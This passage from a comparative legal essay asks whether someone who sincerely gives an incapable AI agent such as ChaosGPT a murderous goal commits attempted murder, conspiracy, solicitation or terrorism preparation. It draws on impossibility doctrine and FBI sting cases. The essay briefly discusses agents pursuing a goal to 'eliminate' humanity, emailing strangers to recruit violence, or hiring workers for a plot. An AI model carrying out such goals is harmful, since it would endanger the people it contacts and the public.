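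New Jersey has a reasonableness test too, but it does not apply to someone who has already done everything he thinks is needed to cause a death. In *State v. Smith* (1993), an appeal court there upheld the attempted-murder conviction of a jail inmate who knew he had HIV and bit a guard. The defence argued that a bite could not pass on the virus. The judges held that it was enough that Smith believed it could and wanted the guard to die. An operator who wrongly thinks his text-only agent will kill people has made a similar mistake.

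The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission concluded that most American courts would accept a defence of inherent impossibility. Few cases support this conclusion, because hardly anybody has been tried for attempting murder by magic. The best-known passage on the subject, about a "voodoo doctor" who has just arrived from Haiti, comes from a dissent in a 1933 Pennsylvania case and describes an imaginary defendant. The Model Penal Code's drafters knew of no reported case in which the hopelessness of the method suggested that the accused would never succeed.

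The Commission gave two reasons for the defence, both taken from an article by a commentator named Brodie. One is that a spell creates no risk, whereas shooting into an empty bed creates at least some. The other is that intent is hard to prove in such cases, as in *Smallwood*. If a man tries to poison somebody with aspirin, a jury may fairly wonder whether he wanted the victim to die. This second reason doesn't apply to an operator who has written in his diary that he hopes the agent works, because the diary is evidence of his intent.

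The Commission proposed that conduct should count as an attempt only if it was "reasonably adapted" to committing the crime. Congress blocked the city's new criminal code in 2023, so the proposal never became law. Even under that test, lawyers could still dispute whether directing an AI agent to kill was reasonably adapted to murder. An agent with a payment card, for example, can buy things, and many murders involve a purchase.

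In *Commonwealth v. Kennedy* (1897), a man had put rat poison on another man's moustache cup, and his lawyer objected that nobody had proved the dose was large enough to kill. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, upheld the conviction, reasoning that courts should weigh how near the accused came to success against the gravity of the crime and the harm likely to follow. A prosecutor could therefore argue that killing everyone is the gravest crime there is, so even a tiny chance of it should suffice. But on that argument almost any act, including typing the goal into a word processor, would count as an attempt if the goal were grave enough.

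### Germany

German law starts from the accused's beliefs, and German courts have punished impossible attempts since 1880. Under section 23(3) of the Criminal Code, if an offender failed to see, from “gross lack of understanding”, that his means or his target made success completely impossible, the court still convicts him but may reduce the sentence as it sees fit or impose none.

The Federal Court of Justice interpreted "gross lack of understanding" narrowly in 1995. A woman had sprayed insecticide on her husband's food to kill him, but used far too little. The court held that this was not gross lack of understanding, which requires ideas about cause and effect so wrong that anybody with ordinary knowledge would see the error at once. Insecticide is poisonous, and the woman was mistaken only about how much she needed.

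German courts and nearly all commentators treat magic differently. They hold that a person who tries to kill by a curse or a prayer has not made a punishable attempt, although the code contains no such exception. The usual explanation is that he is only wishing, because he relies on forces that nobody can control. It is a little odd that a person can be convicted of attempted murder for using camomile tea he believes is deadly, but not for using a curse he believes is deadly.

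The earnest operator's case is probably closer to the insecticide case. Software can send messages, spend money and break into computers, and all three have led to deaths. Someone who expects GPT-3.5 to do enough of this to kill everyone is badly wrong about how much it can do, but he is not relying on supernatural forces. A German judge might still find gross lack of understanding if the operator knew how the program worked and had watched it spend half an hour on Google. If the court followed the pharmacist's case, it might find that the attempt had never begun.

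### Austria, Italy, Japan and India

Austria's code is the closest to Germany's in language and tradition, but it has the opposite rule. Under section 15(3), an attempt is not punishable if the crime was possible “under no circumstances” because of the nature of the act or of its target. Austrian judges apply this strictly, setting aside the details of the case and asking whether a crime of that sort, committed in that way, is unthinkable. Many Austrian scholars prefer to ask whether an informed observer at the scene would have thought the plan could succeed.

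Both tests depend on how one describes the act. “Killing people by means of an AI agent” is not unthinkable, and was not in 2023, but “killing people by having GPT-3.5 write documents in a folder” is unthinkable. An Austrian judge who ignored the details of the model and its tools might convict, while one who considered them would have to acquit. The second description is more natural for the text-only agent, because the lack of any means of acting is a basic feature of the plan.

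In Italy, an act must be dangerous to count as an attempt. Article 56 of the Penal Code requires "suitable acts" that are unequivocally directed at committing a crime. Article 49 rules out punishment if the harmful or dangerous result was impossible because the act was unsuitable or its target was absent. Judges assess suitability from the accused's position at the time, so a plan's failure does not by itself make it unsuitable. An AI agent that can only save files to a folder is unsuitable even by this standard.

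After an acquittal under article 49, the judge can still order a security measure, such as supervised release, for a person who has shown that he is dangerous. No other country discussed here has quite the same arrangement. It suits the earnest operator, who has shown that he wants people dead but has not endangered anybody, because the court can supervise him without convicting him of attempted murder.

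Japan's Penal Code does not mention impossibility, so the courts have had to work out a rule. In 1917 the country's highest court considered two people who had mixed sulphur into a man's food and medicine to kill him. The sulphur gave him stomach pains, and they later strangled him. The judges held that sulphur given in this way could never kill, so in giving it to him the pair were guilty of injuring him but not of attempted murder. The case clearly illustrates the Model Penal Code drafters' argument that a killer whose first method fails will look for another.

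In 1962 the Supreme Court of Japan reached the opposite result, upholding the attempted murder convictions of a group who had injected air into a woman's veins. The amount was well below what the experts considered lethal, but the court reasoned that nobody could rule out a danger of death, which depended on the victim's health and other circumstances.

The two rulings differ in whether other circumstances on the day could have led to a death. A weaker victim might have died from the air, but the judges did not think the sulphur would have killed anyone. With the agent that acts in the world, one of the strangers it writes to might have been a chemist with a grudge. With the text-only agent, nothing leaves the computer, so nobody's character or health could have changed the result. A Japanese court would therefore have some reason to treat the two earnest operators differently, even though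 they have the same wish and use the same model.

In a famous example from the general section on attempts in India's criminal code, a man who puts his hand into an empty pocket to steal is guilty. The example dates from the Penal Code of 1860, and Parliament kept it in section 62 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, which replaced that code in July 2024. Read alone, the example suggests that guilt depends on what the defendant believed.

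The Calcutta High Court read it more narrowly in *Asgarali Pradhania v. Emperor* (1933). A man had tried to make a pregnant woman swallow a powder and a liquid to cause a miscarriage, but the prosecution could not show that either would have caused one. The court acquitted him of the attempt. It distinguished the pickpocket, who fails because of something outside himself, from a man who fails because of the means he chose. An operator who chooses GPT-3.5 is like the second man. But an Indian judge would not have to follow the ruling. It is old, came from one regional court, and concerned miscarriage, whereas attempted murder has its own section in the new code, section 109.

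### Results for the two earnest operators

The table applies each rule to a charge of attempted murder. The last two columns also account for the rules on preparation, which often decide the case before impossibility comes up.

| Jurisdiction | Does the agent's weakness defeat the charge? | Guilty with a text-only agent? | Guilty with an agent that acts in the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | No | No, only preparation | Probably not, for the same reason |
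| Canada | No | Probably not, only preparation | Uncertain |
| Australia (federal code) | No | Probably not, only preparation | Uncertain |
| States with limb (b) of the Model Penal Code | No, though a few allow a lesser sentence or dismissal | Yes if he thinks his own part is done; otherwise a close call | Probably |
| Minnesota | Only if it was obvious to a normal person | Doubtful | Possibly |
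| Iowa | Only if his expectations were unreasonable | Possibly, if he truly expected deaths | Possibly, on the same condition |
| Germany | No, but the judge may waive the sentence | Probably not, because the attempt has not begun | Probably not, unless he expects harm almost at once |
| Austria | Yes, if success was impossible in any circumstances | No | Probably not |
| Italy | Yes, if the act was unsuitable | No, but supervision is possible | Probably not, but supervision is possible |
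| Japan | Yes, if there was no danger at all | No | Probably not |
| India | Unclear | Probably not | Uncertain |

England and Italy have opposite rules on impossibility, but courts in both countries would probably acquit both men. The difference in rules therefore decides fewer of these cases than one would expect from the LessWrong argument about ChaosGPT. It matters most in the United States, where attempt liability begins early enough for a prompt to count. It would matter elsewhere if an agent got further before failing, for example by sending someone a package that its operator wrongly believed was a bomb. An English court would very likely convict that operator, but an Italian court might not.

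The danger-based entries also depend on what the prosecutor charges, because an Austrian or Italian court would ask whether the crime in the indictment was possible. An agent that could never destroy humanity might still be able to help kill one person, and someone who wants everyone dead also wants that person dead. If the agent had contacted a particular person, a prosecutor in either country would do better to charge the attempted murder of that person than an attempt to destroy humanity.

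### Spells, pop-guns and unloaded guns

Courts treat trying to kill with a spell differently from trying to kill with an unloaded gun because the mistakes are different. Someone who pulls the trigger of an unloaded gun is wrong about one fact and could easily have been right, whereas someone who casts a spell is wrong about how the world works and would fail under any circumstances. In 1953 the Fukuoka High Court in Japan upheld an attempted murder conviction against a man who had grabbed a policeman's pistol, aimed it at the officer and pulled the trigger, though the pistol was empty. The judges reasoned that people expect a policeman on duty to carry a loaded gun, so the act was dangerous by ordinary standards.

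*Defense: Impossibility*, a section of an American textbook, notes that even voodoo is a poor example of a method that cannot work, because a victim who believes in it might die of fright. It gives a better example, a man who tries to sink a battleship with a pop-gun. The pop-gun is also a better comparison for ChaosGPT than the voodoo doll. Firing at a ship can sink it, but a pop-gun is far too weak to do so.

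GPT-3.5 was comparable to a pop-gun as a means of destroying humanity. As a means of killing one person, it was closer to the insecticide on the husband's food, the right general sort of method in too small a dose. Comparing it to an unloaded gun overstates its capability, because someone who finds a gun empty can load it and fire, but nothing an ordinary user could have added to Auto-GPT in April 2023 would have made it able to kill everyone.

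Whether the mistake was obvious is a separate question, and it is the one that matters in Minnesota, in Iowa and under section 23(3) in Germany. A person of normal understanding in 2023 had no easy way to know what these programs could do. The user on OpenAI's forum who thought that ChaosGPT might break into a country's nuclear weapons was wrong, but he was not a crank. Within two months of the video, hundreds of scientists and company leaders had signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People of similar standing have never signed such a statement about harming people with dolls. The signatories were mostly thinking of future AI systems, but a frightened or hopeful reader could easily have missed the distinction.

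The operator's own knowledge could instead favour acquittal. Somebody who had installed Auto-GPT, set up its tools and watched it get stuck would have known more about its limits than an ordinary newspaper reader did. Iowa's test depends on the facts known to the accused, so it could convict a layman but acquit his more technical neighbour, whose expectations would have been unreasonable.

Agents have become far more capable since 2023, and this weakens the defence in two ways. Under a danger-based rule, fewer agents are harmless, so fewer operators can use the defence. Under the tests based on whether a mistake was obvious or unreasonable, even an operator whose agent is incapable is in a worse position than he would have been in 2023. Once some agents can do serious damage, trusting one that can't looks much more like picking up the policeman's empty pistol. Finding out how many current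 agents could do real damage requires measurement, but a court can decide what ordinary people would expect without it.

The release of stronger models helps defendants who still use old ones. An operator who used GPT-3.5 in 2023 was using roughly what was available to him, so his choice of model was little evidence of his intentions. If someone uses GPT-3.5 today, when much stronger models are easily available, a jury could reasonably infer that he never meant the plan to work.

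Courts would also have to judge an operator's mistake by what people knew when he started the agent. Jurors who use powerful agents every day may find it hard to remember how little the early ones could do. They could easily conclude that ChaosGPT was a serious danger in 2023, because a program with the same five goals might be one now.

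## Statutes and rulings on conspiracy, solicitation and preparation

An English court would probably acquit an operator of attempted murder even if he wanted people to die, because giving an AI agent a goal is only preparation for murder. Prosecutors can bring other charges against people whose acts fall short of an attempt. A *preparation offence* covers getting ready for a serious crime, and the broadest of these offences concern terrorism. Conspiracy requires a second person to agree with, and solicitation requires a second person to ask, so an operator acting alone can be guilty of either only if his AI agent counts as a person.

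### Conspiring with an AI agent

Under section 1(1) of England's *Criminal Law Act 1977*, a person commits conspiracy if he “agrees with any other person or persons” on a course of conduct that will involve a crime if they carry it out as they intend. In English statutes, "person" normally covers humans, companies and other bodies of people. Section 2(2) makes the word even less likely to cover software here, because it says that someone whose only partner is a child under the age of criminal responsibility, which is ten in England, is not guilty of conspiracy. Since even a nine-year-old who understands and supports the plan doesn't count as a second conspirator, a language model is unlikely to.

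American federal courts reached a similar result with undercover informers. In the Fifth Circuit's *Sears v. United States* (1965), Georgia sheriff Julian Sears had agreed to protect an illegal whisky business for $250 a week. Dorsey Davis, the bootlegger who paid him, was secretly working for federal investigators. The appeal court held that an agreement with Davis alone could not be a conspiracy, because “it takes two to conspire” and Davis meant the plan to fail. The rule is still in use, and appears almost word for word in the Ninth Circuit's *Conspiracy—Sears Charge*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, revised in April 2019.

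Davis could have joined the plot in earnest, but a court would not accept that GPT-3.5 could, because the law does not treat software as having intentions. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, finds that most international lawyers take the same position and regard even the most advanced autonomous weapons as mere means of warfare.

Asil and Wollmann (2024) make a contrary argument from competition law in *Can Machines Commit Crimes Under U.S. Antitrust Laws?* They imagine that a company's language model writes to a rival's pricing manager, proposing that both firms raise prices, and the manager agrees. They argue that this satisfies the requirements of agreement and intent in the main American antitrust statute, and that both firms and the manager could be criminally liable. Even if they are right, their example has a company behind the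 model and a human manager at the rival, whereas a lone operator's agent has nobody behind it except the operator. American antitrust law already holds that a company cannot conspire with a subsidiary it wholly owns, and a person is even less separate from their own copy of Auto-GPT.

The Model Penal Code makes conspiracy easier to prosecute. Section 5.03 treats each defendant's guilt separately, so a person can be guilty of conspiracy even if the other party was only pretending to agree. Sheriff Sears would have had no defence under this rule. Hawaii adopted the same approach. According to the official commentary on *Criminal conspiracy* (1972) in the Hawaii Revised Statutes, the offence needs no "meeting of the minds", and the partner's irresponsibility or incapacity makes no difference.

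The one-sided rule removes the need for the partner to be guilty, but section 5.03 still requires the partner to be "another person", and an AI agent may not be one. Section 1.13(8) of the *Model Penal Code* provides that "person" includes any natural person and, where relevant, a corporation or an unincorporated association. The word "includes" leaves a little room for additions, but everything on the list is a human being or a group of them, and American judges usually resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

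The rule could apply to someone who mistakes a chatbot for a person. The Code's drafters judged a conspirator by the situation as he saw it, and thought it enough that he believed he was agreeing with someone. A man who plots a massacre online with what he takes to be a human extremist might therefore be guilty of conspiracy even if the extremist was software. The earnest operator makes no such mistake, because he knows that he is using software. If he thinks his agent is clever enough to count as a person, he is mistaken about a legal definition, which puts him in much the same position as the traveller who wrongly thought the law banned his cheese.

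Some reformers have rejected the one-sided rule. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report #12* proposed that the defendant “and at least one other person” must both satisfy the elements of the offence. Under that wording, a prosecutor would have to prove that the agent had a guilty mind.

### Why the pair are exposed

The two people who plan together face much more serious criminal liability than the lone operator whose agent also writes only text. In England, their offence is complete once they agree. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors that conspirators need not do anything to carry out the agreement, and that one who repents immediately afterwards is still guilty. The pair could therefore be convicted without ever installing the agent, and the maximum sentence for conspiracy to murder is life imprisonment. The lone operator, who has the same wish and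 the same plans, has probably committed neither conspiracy nor attempted murder.

The usual justification for conspiracy liability is that groups are more dangerous than individuals, because partners can divide the work and hold each other to the plan. This is a good reason to arrest two bank robbers early, but it is weaker for two people prompting GPT-3.5, because their partnership doesn't make the model more capable. Working together might still make them more dangerous, since one may persuade the other to try something else when the agent gets stuck.

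Under section 2(2)(a) of England's *Criminal Law Act 1977*, a married couple or civil partners who agree only with each other are also not guilty of conspiracy, however dangerous their plan. Such a couple could direct AI agents toward mass harm and, like a lone operator, not be guilty of conspiracy.

The agent's weakness does not give the pair a defence, although it might have in the 1970s. In *DPP v Nock* (1978), two men agreed to extract cocaine from a powder that contained none. The House of Lords quashed their conspiracy convictions because the plan could never have produced the drug. Parliament reversed that result in 1981 by adding section 1(1)(b), which covers an agreement that would lead to a crime “but for the existence of facts which render the commission of the offence” impossible. The agent's inability to kill anyone is the same sort of fact as the absence of cocaine in the powder.

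The pair can't rely on a refusal by the agent either. The Crown Prosecution Service cites *R v Bolton* as ruling that conspirators remain liable when their plan depends on an innocent party who then fails to do his part. There is no obvious reason why the rule should be different for a model that declines to answer.

The leading American ruling is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Jimenez Recio* (2003). Police had seized a truckload of drugs and then had the drivers page someone to collect it. They arrested Recio and another man who turned up. A lower court had held that a conspiracy ends once the government has made its object impossible, which would have protected anybody who joined after the seizure. Justice Breyer rejected this because the essence of a conspiracy is the agreement to commit an unlawful act. Recio's plan became impossible only when the police seized the drugs,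 whereas the pair's plan was impossible from the start. But if the agreement is what matters, that difference shouldn't protect the pair from liability.

In *Dynar*, the Supreme Court of Canada held that impossibility is no more a defence to conspiracy than to attempt, because the conspirators have agreed to do something that would be a crime if the facts were as they believed. Conspiracy still requires a real agreement between at least two people, so the conspiracy charge against Dynar depended on his having a partner, while the attempt charge did not.

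Many American statutes also require an *overt act*, a step by one of the conspirators to carry out the plan. It can be much smaller than the substantial step needed for an attempt. Under the commentary in the Hawaii Revised Statutes, any act in pursuance of the plan is enough, so starting the agent would plainly qualify. The Model Penal Code requires no overt act when the planned crime is as serious as murder. It allows lesser sentences for hopeless conspiracies, but only if a judge finds that neither the plan nor the defendants were dangerous.

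Germany also treats the pair more harshly than the lone operator. Section 30(2) of its Criminal Code punishes people who agree to commit a serious crime together, even if they never begin an attempt. German courts expect the main features of the agreed crime to be settled, and "destroy humanity" leaves out where, when and how. If the pair had settled those details, a court could convict them. The rule on gross lack of understanding also applies, so the judge could waive their sentence if their faith in a text-only agent was absurd enough.

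The pair's best defence is that they did not mean to kill anyone. If they set up the agent as a joke, they agreed only to make a video. This kind of defence succeeded in *United States v. Valle*, where the judges treated online plans to kidnap women as shared fantasy. The pair might also argue that they were still negotiating, because English courts do not treat a discussion as an agreement while substantial matters remain open. That argument looks weak once they have chosen a goal and divided the work.

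### Asking an agent to kill

Giving an AI agent a murderous goal is not solicitation under section 5.02 of the Model Penal Code. That section applies to someone who commands, encourages or requests “another person” to engage in specific criminal conduct, and the definition that excludes software as a conspirator also excludes it here. The act otherwise closely resembles solicitation, since the operator gives an order and hopes that something else will carry it out.

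The federal statute, the U.S. Code's *Solicitation to commit a crime of violence* (2021), also requires an intent that “another person” commit the crime. Its maximum sentence is twenty years when the crime solicited carries life imprisonment or death. Under subsection (c), it is no defence that the person solicited “lacked the state of mind required”, was incompetent or could not be prosecuted. All of this is true of GPT-3.5, but the subsection is about excuses that a *person* might have.

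Even if a court did read the word that broadly, the agent's incapability would be evidence in the operator's favour. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Culpability of Solicitee*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors, quotes a Senate report's observation that asking a young child to commit a crime “may indicate the solicitor's lack of serious purpose”. Asking a program that gets stuck on Google may indicate the same thing. That inference depends on whether the operator knew the agent was incapable. An adult will almost always know that he is talking to a child, but many people in 2023 did not know how weak these agents were.

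Congress made solicitation a crime because it thought that anyone who makes a “serious effort” to get another person to commit violence is clearly dangerous, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Overview of Solicitation*. An operator who earnestly directs an incapable AI agent toward mass harm has made an effort of a kind, and his character may be no better than that of someone who approaches a hired killer. But he has not given the idea to another person. The agent stops when he closes the program, while a person who hears such a request may act on it months later, when whoever made it has lost interest.

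England replaced its offence of incitement with three offences in sections 44 to 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007. Section 44 applies to someone who does an act “capable of encouraging or assisting” an offence and intends to encourage or assist it. Sections 45 and 46 apply to someone who believes that an offence, or one of several, will be committed with his help. Section 44's wording is wider than that of the American statutes because it does not mention another person. Section 47 allows a conviction when the person encouraged would have had no guilty mind, as long as the defendant would have had one if he had done the act himself.

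A prosecutor could try to fit an AI agent into this scheme, but the operator must encourage an offence, and only a person can commit one. If the agent is a tool, the offence would be the operator's own murder of the victims, and it would be odd to charge him with encouraging himself. The older English offence of soliciting murder, in section 4 of the Offences against the Person Act 1861, fits no better, because it requires the defendant to solicit or encourage "any person". Section 30(1) of the German code likewise requires the defendant to try to get another person to commit the crime.

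The 2007 Act is more useful against people who share agents with others. Users of OpenAI's forum passed around a version of ChaosGPT's goals, and somebody who did that to help a stranger kill people could fall within section 44. Here the agent's quality does matter, because the act must be capable of encouraging or assisting the offence. A useless program would not assist anybody, though the accompanying message might encourage them. A tester who publishes her prompts faces little legal risk. Under the Crown Prosecution Service guidance, a mere suspicion that somebody will misuse them does not count as belief, and section 50 gives her a defence if publishing was reasonable in the circumstances.

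### Agents that contact people

An agent with an email account can reach human beings, which removes the main obstacle to both charges. Suppose the agent in the fourth case writes to a stranger and asks him to poison a town's water supply. If the agent is a tool, the operator has made the request, just as if he had posted a letter. The stranger's refusal would not matter. The commentary in the Hawaii Revised Statutes treats soliciting even an innocent or irresponsible person as criminal, whether or not he does what he is asked. Under section 5.02(2) of the Model Penal Code, it would not matter if the email went to a spam folder and the stranger never saw it.

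The prosecution would still have to prove what the operator intended, and he may never have read the email. The first element listed in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Elements of Solicitation* is intent that another person commit the crime, shown by strong supporting circumstances. An operator who told his agent to recruit helpers had that intent. One who typed "destroy humanity" and left the agent running overnight may have expected it to do everything itself. If he read the sent messages in the morning and let the agent continue, he would have difficulty denying that he wanted recruits.

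The request must also be specific. ChaosGPT's tweet that humans were destructive and that “we must eliminate them” did not request any particular act. An email ordering laboratory glassware is a specific request, but not for a crime. The fourth case therefore depends less on the number of messages than on whether any of them contains a request for violence.

If a stranger agrees to help the agent, the operator may also be guilty of conspiring with that stranger, even if the two have never spoken. Sheriff Sears had never met the two men who owned and worked at the still, and his only connection to them was Davis, an informer. The Fifth Circuit held that Sears could still be guilty of conspiring with them, because he knew that Davis had helpers and he had agreed to protect them. Davis could link conspirators even though he could not be one himself, and there is no obvious reason why software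 could not do the same. The operator would have to know that his agent was recruiting people, because otherwise there would be no agreement between him and the stranger.

AI agents can hire people to carry out physical tasks at low cost. On RentAHuman, a site where agents hire people for errands, one agent advertised in February 2026 for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona. Krook argues that the guilt of such workers depends on what they know, and that a worker who suspects a crime and avoids asking questions may be guilty through wilful ignorance. A worker who knows nothing is an innocent agent and has not conspired with the operator. An operator who hides the plan from his workers therefore avoids a conspiracy charge but brings the plan closer to an attempt, because the workers have no reason to refuse.

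The use of AI changes much less for ordinary charges. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, concludes that the legal analysis of a user who commits a crime with AI's help is “essentially unchanged”. The same is true of a user who has only planned a crime. Using an agent doesn't reduce the user's guilt, and the agent doesn't count as an accomplice.

### Preparing for terrorism

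JanPro, the LessWrong commenter who wanted ChaosGPT's author prosecuted, suggested a charge of attempted terrorism. In England a prosecutor would more likely use section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006, which applies to a person who intends to commit acts of terrorism, or to help someone else commit them, and engages in “any conduct in preparation” for doing so. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The offence doesn't require a second person or an act that is more than merely preparatory, so it avoids the obstacles to bringing the other charges against an operator who sincerely intends harm. It also doesn't require a particular target. Installing an agent and telling it to plan a massacre would almost certainly be conduct in preparation.

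The difficulty is proving that the massacre would be terrorism. Section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2000 requires that the person be trying to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, so wanting people dead is not enough. When Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport in 2024, prosecutors accepted that the murders were not legally terrorism because there was no evidence that he was advancing a cause. An operator who hates everybody might also fall outside the definition. Terrorism would be easier to prove against an operator who belongs to a movement that believes humanity ought to die out, because that belief is more likely to count as an ideological cause.

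The act must normally also be designed to influence a government or intimidate the public. This requirement is a poor fit for the goal of destroying humanity, since complete success would leave no government to influence and no public to intimidate. A prosecutor could reply that the early attacks would terrify the survivors. English law also waives the requirement when the plan involves firearms or explosives, so a prosecutor would not have to prove it against an operator whose agent had settled on the Tsar Bomba.

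Australia's equivalent, section 101.6 of the federal Criminal Code, covers “any act in preparation for, or planning,” a terrorist act. The maximum sentence is also life imprisonment, and the offence applies even if the defendant has no specific terrorist act in mind. The definition of a terrorist act again requires a political, religious or ideological cause and an intention to coerce a government or intimidate the public, with no exception for explosives.

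The best-known case is that of Faheem Khalid Lodhi, a Sydney architect. Lodhi had used a false name to ask a chemical company about materials that could be used to make explosives, obtained maps of the electricity grid, and kept handwritten notes on making bombs. He had built nothing, and the prosecution could not show that he had settled on a target. A jury convicted him in 2006, and he received a twenty-year sentence. The trial judge, Anthony Whealy, described the legislation as “designed to bite early”. In an earlier appeal in the case, Chief Justice Spigelman said that Parliament meant to cover offenders who had not yet decided precisely what to do.

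Lodhi's enquiry to the chemical company closely resembles the fourth case, in which the agent writes to suppliers without success. If the operator had a terrorist cause, an Australian court would probably convict him. It could also convict the operator with a text-only agent, because section 101.6 covers planning as well as preparation. But Lodhi's methods could have worked for someone more competent, so his case doesn't show how a court would rule when the chosen means could never have killed anyone.

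Germany's section 89a is narrower. As enacted in 2009, it listed the kinds of preparation that count, such as weapons training and obtaining explosives or the essential materials for making them. A 2025 government bill recast the section as an offence of preparing a terrorist crime and added everyday objects, such as a knife or a car, that someone means to use in an attack. An operator whose agent orders bomb materials could fall within the section even under the older list. The section is harder to apply to an agent that only writes text, because courts would have to treat a computer program as the same kind of object as a knife.

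German courts also require a firm intention. In 2014, in the case of a man who had made explosives in his student room in Frankfurt, the Federal Court of Justice held that section 89a was constitutional only if it applied to people who had already firmly decided to carry out the violence. Conditional intent, which can be enough for attempted murder in Germany, is therefore not enough under section 89a. An operator who is curious about what the agent will produce, and thinks he might act on it, has not made that decision.

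None of these offences covers the joker or the tester, because neither intends violence. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 might, because it covers collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist, and the prosecution doesn't have to prove a terrorist purpose. If an agent downloads a bomb-making manual and the operator knowingly keeps it, the operator will need a reasonable excuse. Since 2019 the Act has expressly recognised academic research and journalism as possible excuses, which helps the tester, particularly if she kept proper records. The joker may find it harder to justify keeping the manual for a video. ChaosGPT's news article about a Soviet bomb test would not have caused either of them difficulty, because it would not have been useful enough to a terrorist.

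### Sentences for plans that would not have worked

When sentencing terrorists, English judges consider whether the plan would have worked. Dhiren Barot pleaded guilty to conspiring to murder people using limousines full of gas cylinders, among other things. The sentencing judge gave him life imprisonment with a minimum of forty years. In 2007 the Court of Appeal cut the minimum to thirty, partly because nobody could be certain that his plans would have led to an attempt, or that an attempt would have succeeded.

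In *R v Kahar* (2016), the same court set out six levels of seriousness for offences under section 5, ranging from slight preparations to coming close to mass murder. The court looked mainly at how near the offender had come to an attack, how committed he was and how much harm he intended. An earnest operator would be committed and intend great harm but would not be near an attack, which makes his case difficult to place on a single scale.

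Under the Sentencing Council's guideline, which took effect in 2018 and was revised in 2022, judges assess culpability and harm separately. Culpability depends on the offender's role and how advanced the preparations were. Harm depends on what the plan put at risk and how likely that harm was, taking into account whether the plan was viable. The starting point is life imprisonment with a minimum of thirty-five years for an offender with a leading role whose preparations were complete and very likely to cause multiple deaths. It is four years for very limited preparation in the lowest category of harm.

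The operator with a text-only agent would probably be near the bottom. His preparations were slight, and the agent was not going to kill anyone. A prosecutor could argue for the second-lowest category, which covers plans that risk multiple deaths but are not very likely to cause them, because the operator wanted to kill billions. The defence would answer that a plan with no chance of working risks no deaths, whatever the operator intended.

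English law therefore uses a belief-based rule to decide whether the operator is guilty and something close to a danger-based rule to set the prison term. At sentencing, an expert might have to explain to the judge what the agent could have done if the police had left it running. Two operators who gave the same instruction could receive very different prison terms because one had paid for a more capable model.

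## Court records of plots whose weapons could not work

American prosecutors have won thirty-year sentences against people whose weapons the FBI had already made harmless. These cases are among the closest precedents for punishing someone who sincerely gives an incapable AI agent a murderous goal. But most come from *stings*, in which undercover officers or informants pose as accomplices, so they differ from the case of an operator acting alone with an AI agent.

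### Weapons supplied by the FBI

Mohamed Mohamud was a nineteen-year-old student when he tried to blow up the crowd at Portland's Christmas tree lighting in November 2010. Two FBI agents posing as al-Qaeda men, “Youssef” and “Hussein”, had spent months working with him. Judge Owens (2016) wrote in *United States v. Mohamud* that Mohamud picked the target and said he wanted as many casualties as possible. The agents gave him $2,800 to buy bomb components and rent a flat, and took him to the countryside to watch a test explosion. On the day, he connected the wires in the van, walked away and dialled the number that was supposed to set off the bomb. It didn't explode because the FBI had built a realistic fake. Agents arrested him as he was dialling a second time.

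Prosecutors charged Mohamud under 18 USC 2332a, a federal law on weapons of mass destruction, a term that in American law includes ordinary bombs. The law covers anyone who “attempts or conspires to use” such a weapon, and it allows a life sentence even if nobody is hurt. The bomb's harmlessness was never an issue at the trial. As Owens noted, nobody disputed that Mohamud had tried to blow up the square, and his lawyers argued entrapment instead. The jury convicted him. Prosecutors asked for forty years and the defence for ten, and the judge imposed thirty.

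Glendon Scott Crawford, an industrial mechanic from upstate New York and a member of the Ku Klux Klan, planned to put an industrial x-ray machine in a vehicle and kill Muslims with radiation by remote control. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saratoga County Man Sentenced to 30 Years for Plot to Kill Muslims*, he drove to North Carolina to ask senior Klansmen for money and scouted mosques as targets. An accomplice, Eric Feight, built the remote control. FBI agents posing as businessmen gave Crawford an x-ray device that they had disabled.

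In 2015 a jury convicted Crawford of attempting to produce and use a radiological device, conspiring to use a weapon of mass destruction, and distributing information about such weapons. He received thirty years in prison, five more than the minimum. Feight pleaded guilty to supporting terrorists and received just over eight years.

The radiation statute applies to a device that is “capable of and designed or intended to endanger human life”. Crawford's disabled machine was not capable of endangering anybody, so he might have had a decent defence if prosecutors had charged him only with possessing it. An attempt charge avoids this problem because it concerns the device he was trying to make. The indictment, which his lawyers quoted in *Motion for Relief* (2015), described an x-ray system that he “planned to modify”.

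On appeal, Crawford's lawyers argued that the law covered only dirty bombs, which scatter radioactive material. The Second Circuit rejected this argument in *United States v. Crawford* (2017). It also rejected his claim that the weapon's design was not life-threatening, because he had clearly sought to build something capable of mass murder and had said so several times.

### Plots that were mostly talk

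The Liberty City Seven, a group of men from a poor part of Miami, did not even have a fake weapon. Their leader, Narseal Batiste, ran a construction company and a small religious group that practised martial arts. In 2005 and 2006 he told two FBI informants, one of whom was posing as al-Qaeda's representative, that he meant to destroy the Sears Tower in Chicago. He asked for machine guns, rocket launchers, boots and $50,000 in cash. The informant brought the boots and later a video camera. Democracy Now! (2006) quoted the FBI's deputy director calling the plan “aspirational rather than operational”.

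Prosecutors charged the men with four conspiracies: two to give material support to terrorism, one to bomb buildings, and one to wage war on the United States. The informants could not count as conspirators under the rule in Sheriff Sears's case, but the men could conspire with each other.

The evidence was thin and at times comic. According to the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Augustin* (2011), the men took an oath to al-Qaeda that the FBI had written. One apparently garbled it and swore loyalty to himself. Some of them photographed and filmed federal buildings for a supposed attack on the FBI, and Batiste mistook a courthouse complex for an FBI office.

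The first trial, in 2007, ended with one acquittal and no verdict on the other six men. A second jury could not agree on any of the six. In 2009 a third jury acquitted one man and convicted five. Three of the five were convicted only of the material-support conspiracies.

Two of those three argued on appeal that taking pictures of buildings from public places did not amount to material support. The judges agreed that the pictures would not have helped the plot, but upheld the convictions because the men had volunteered themselves and the statute counts people as a form of support. Still, the judges described the evidence against all three as "far from overwhelming".

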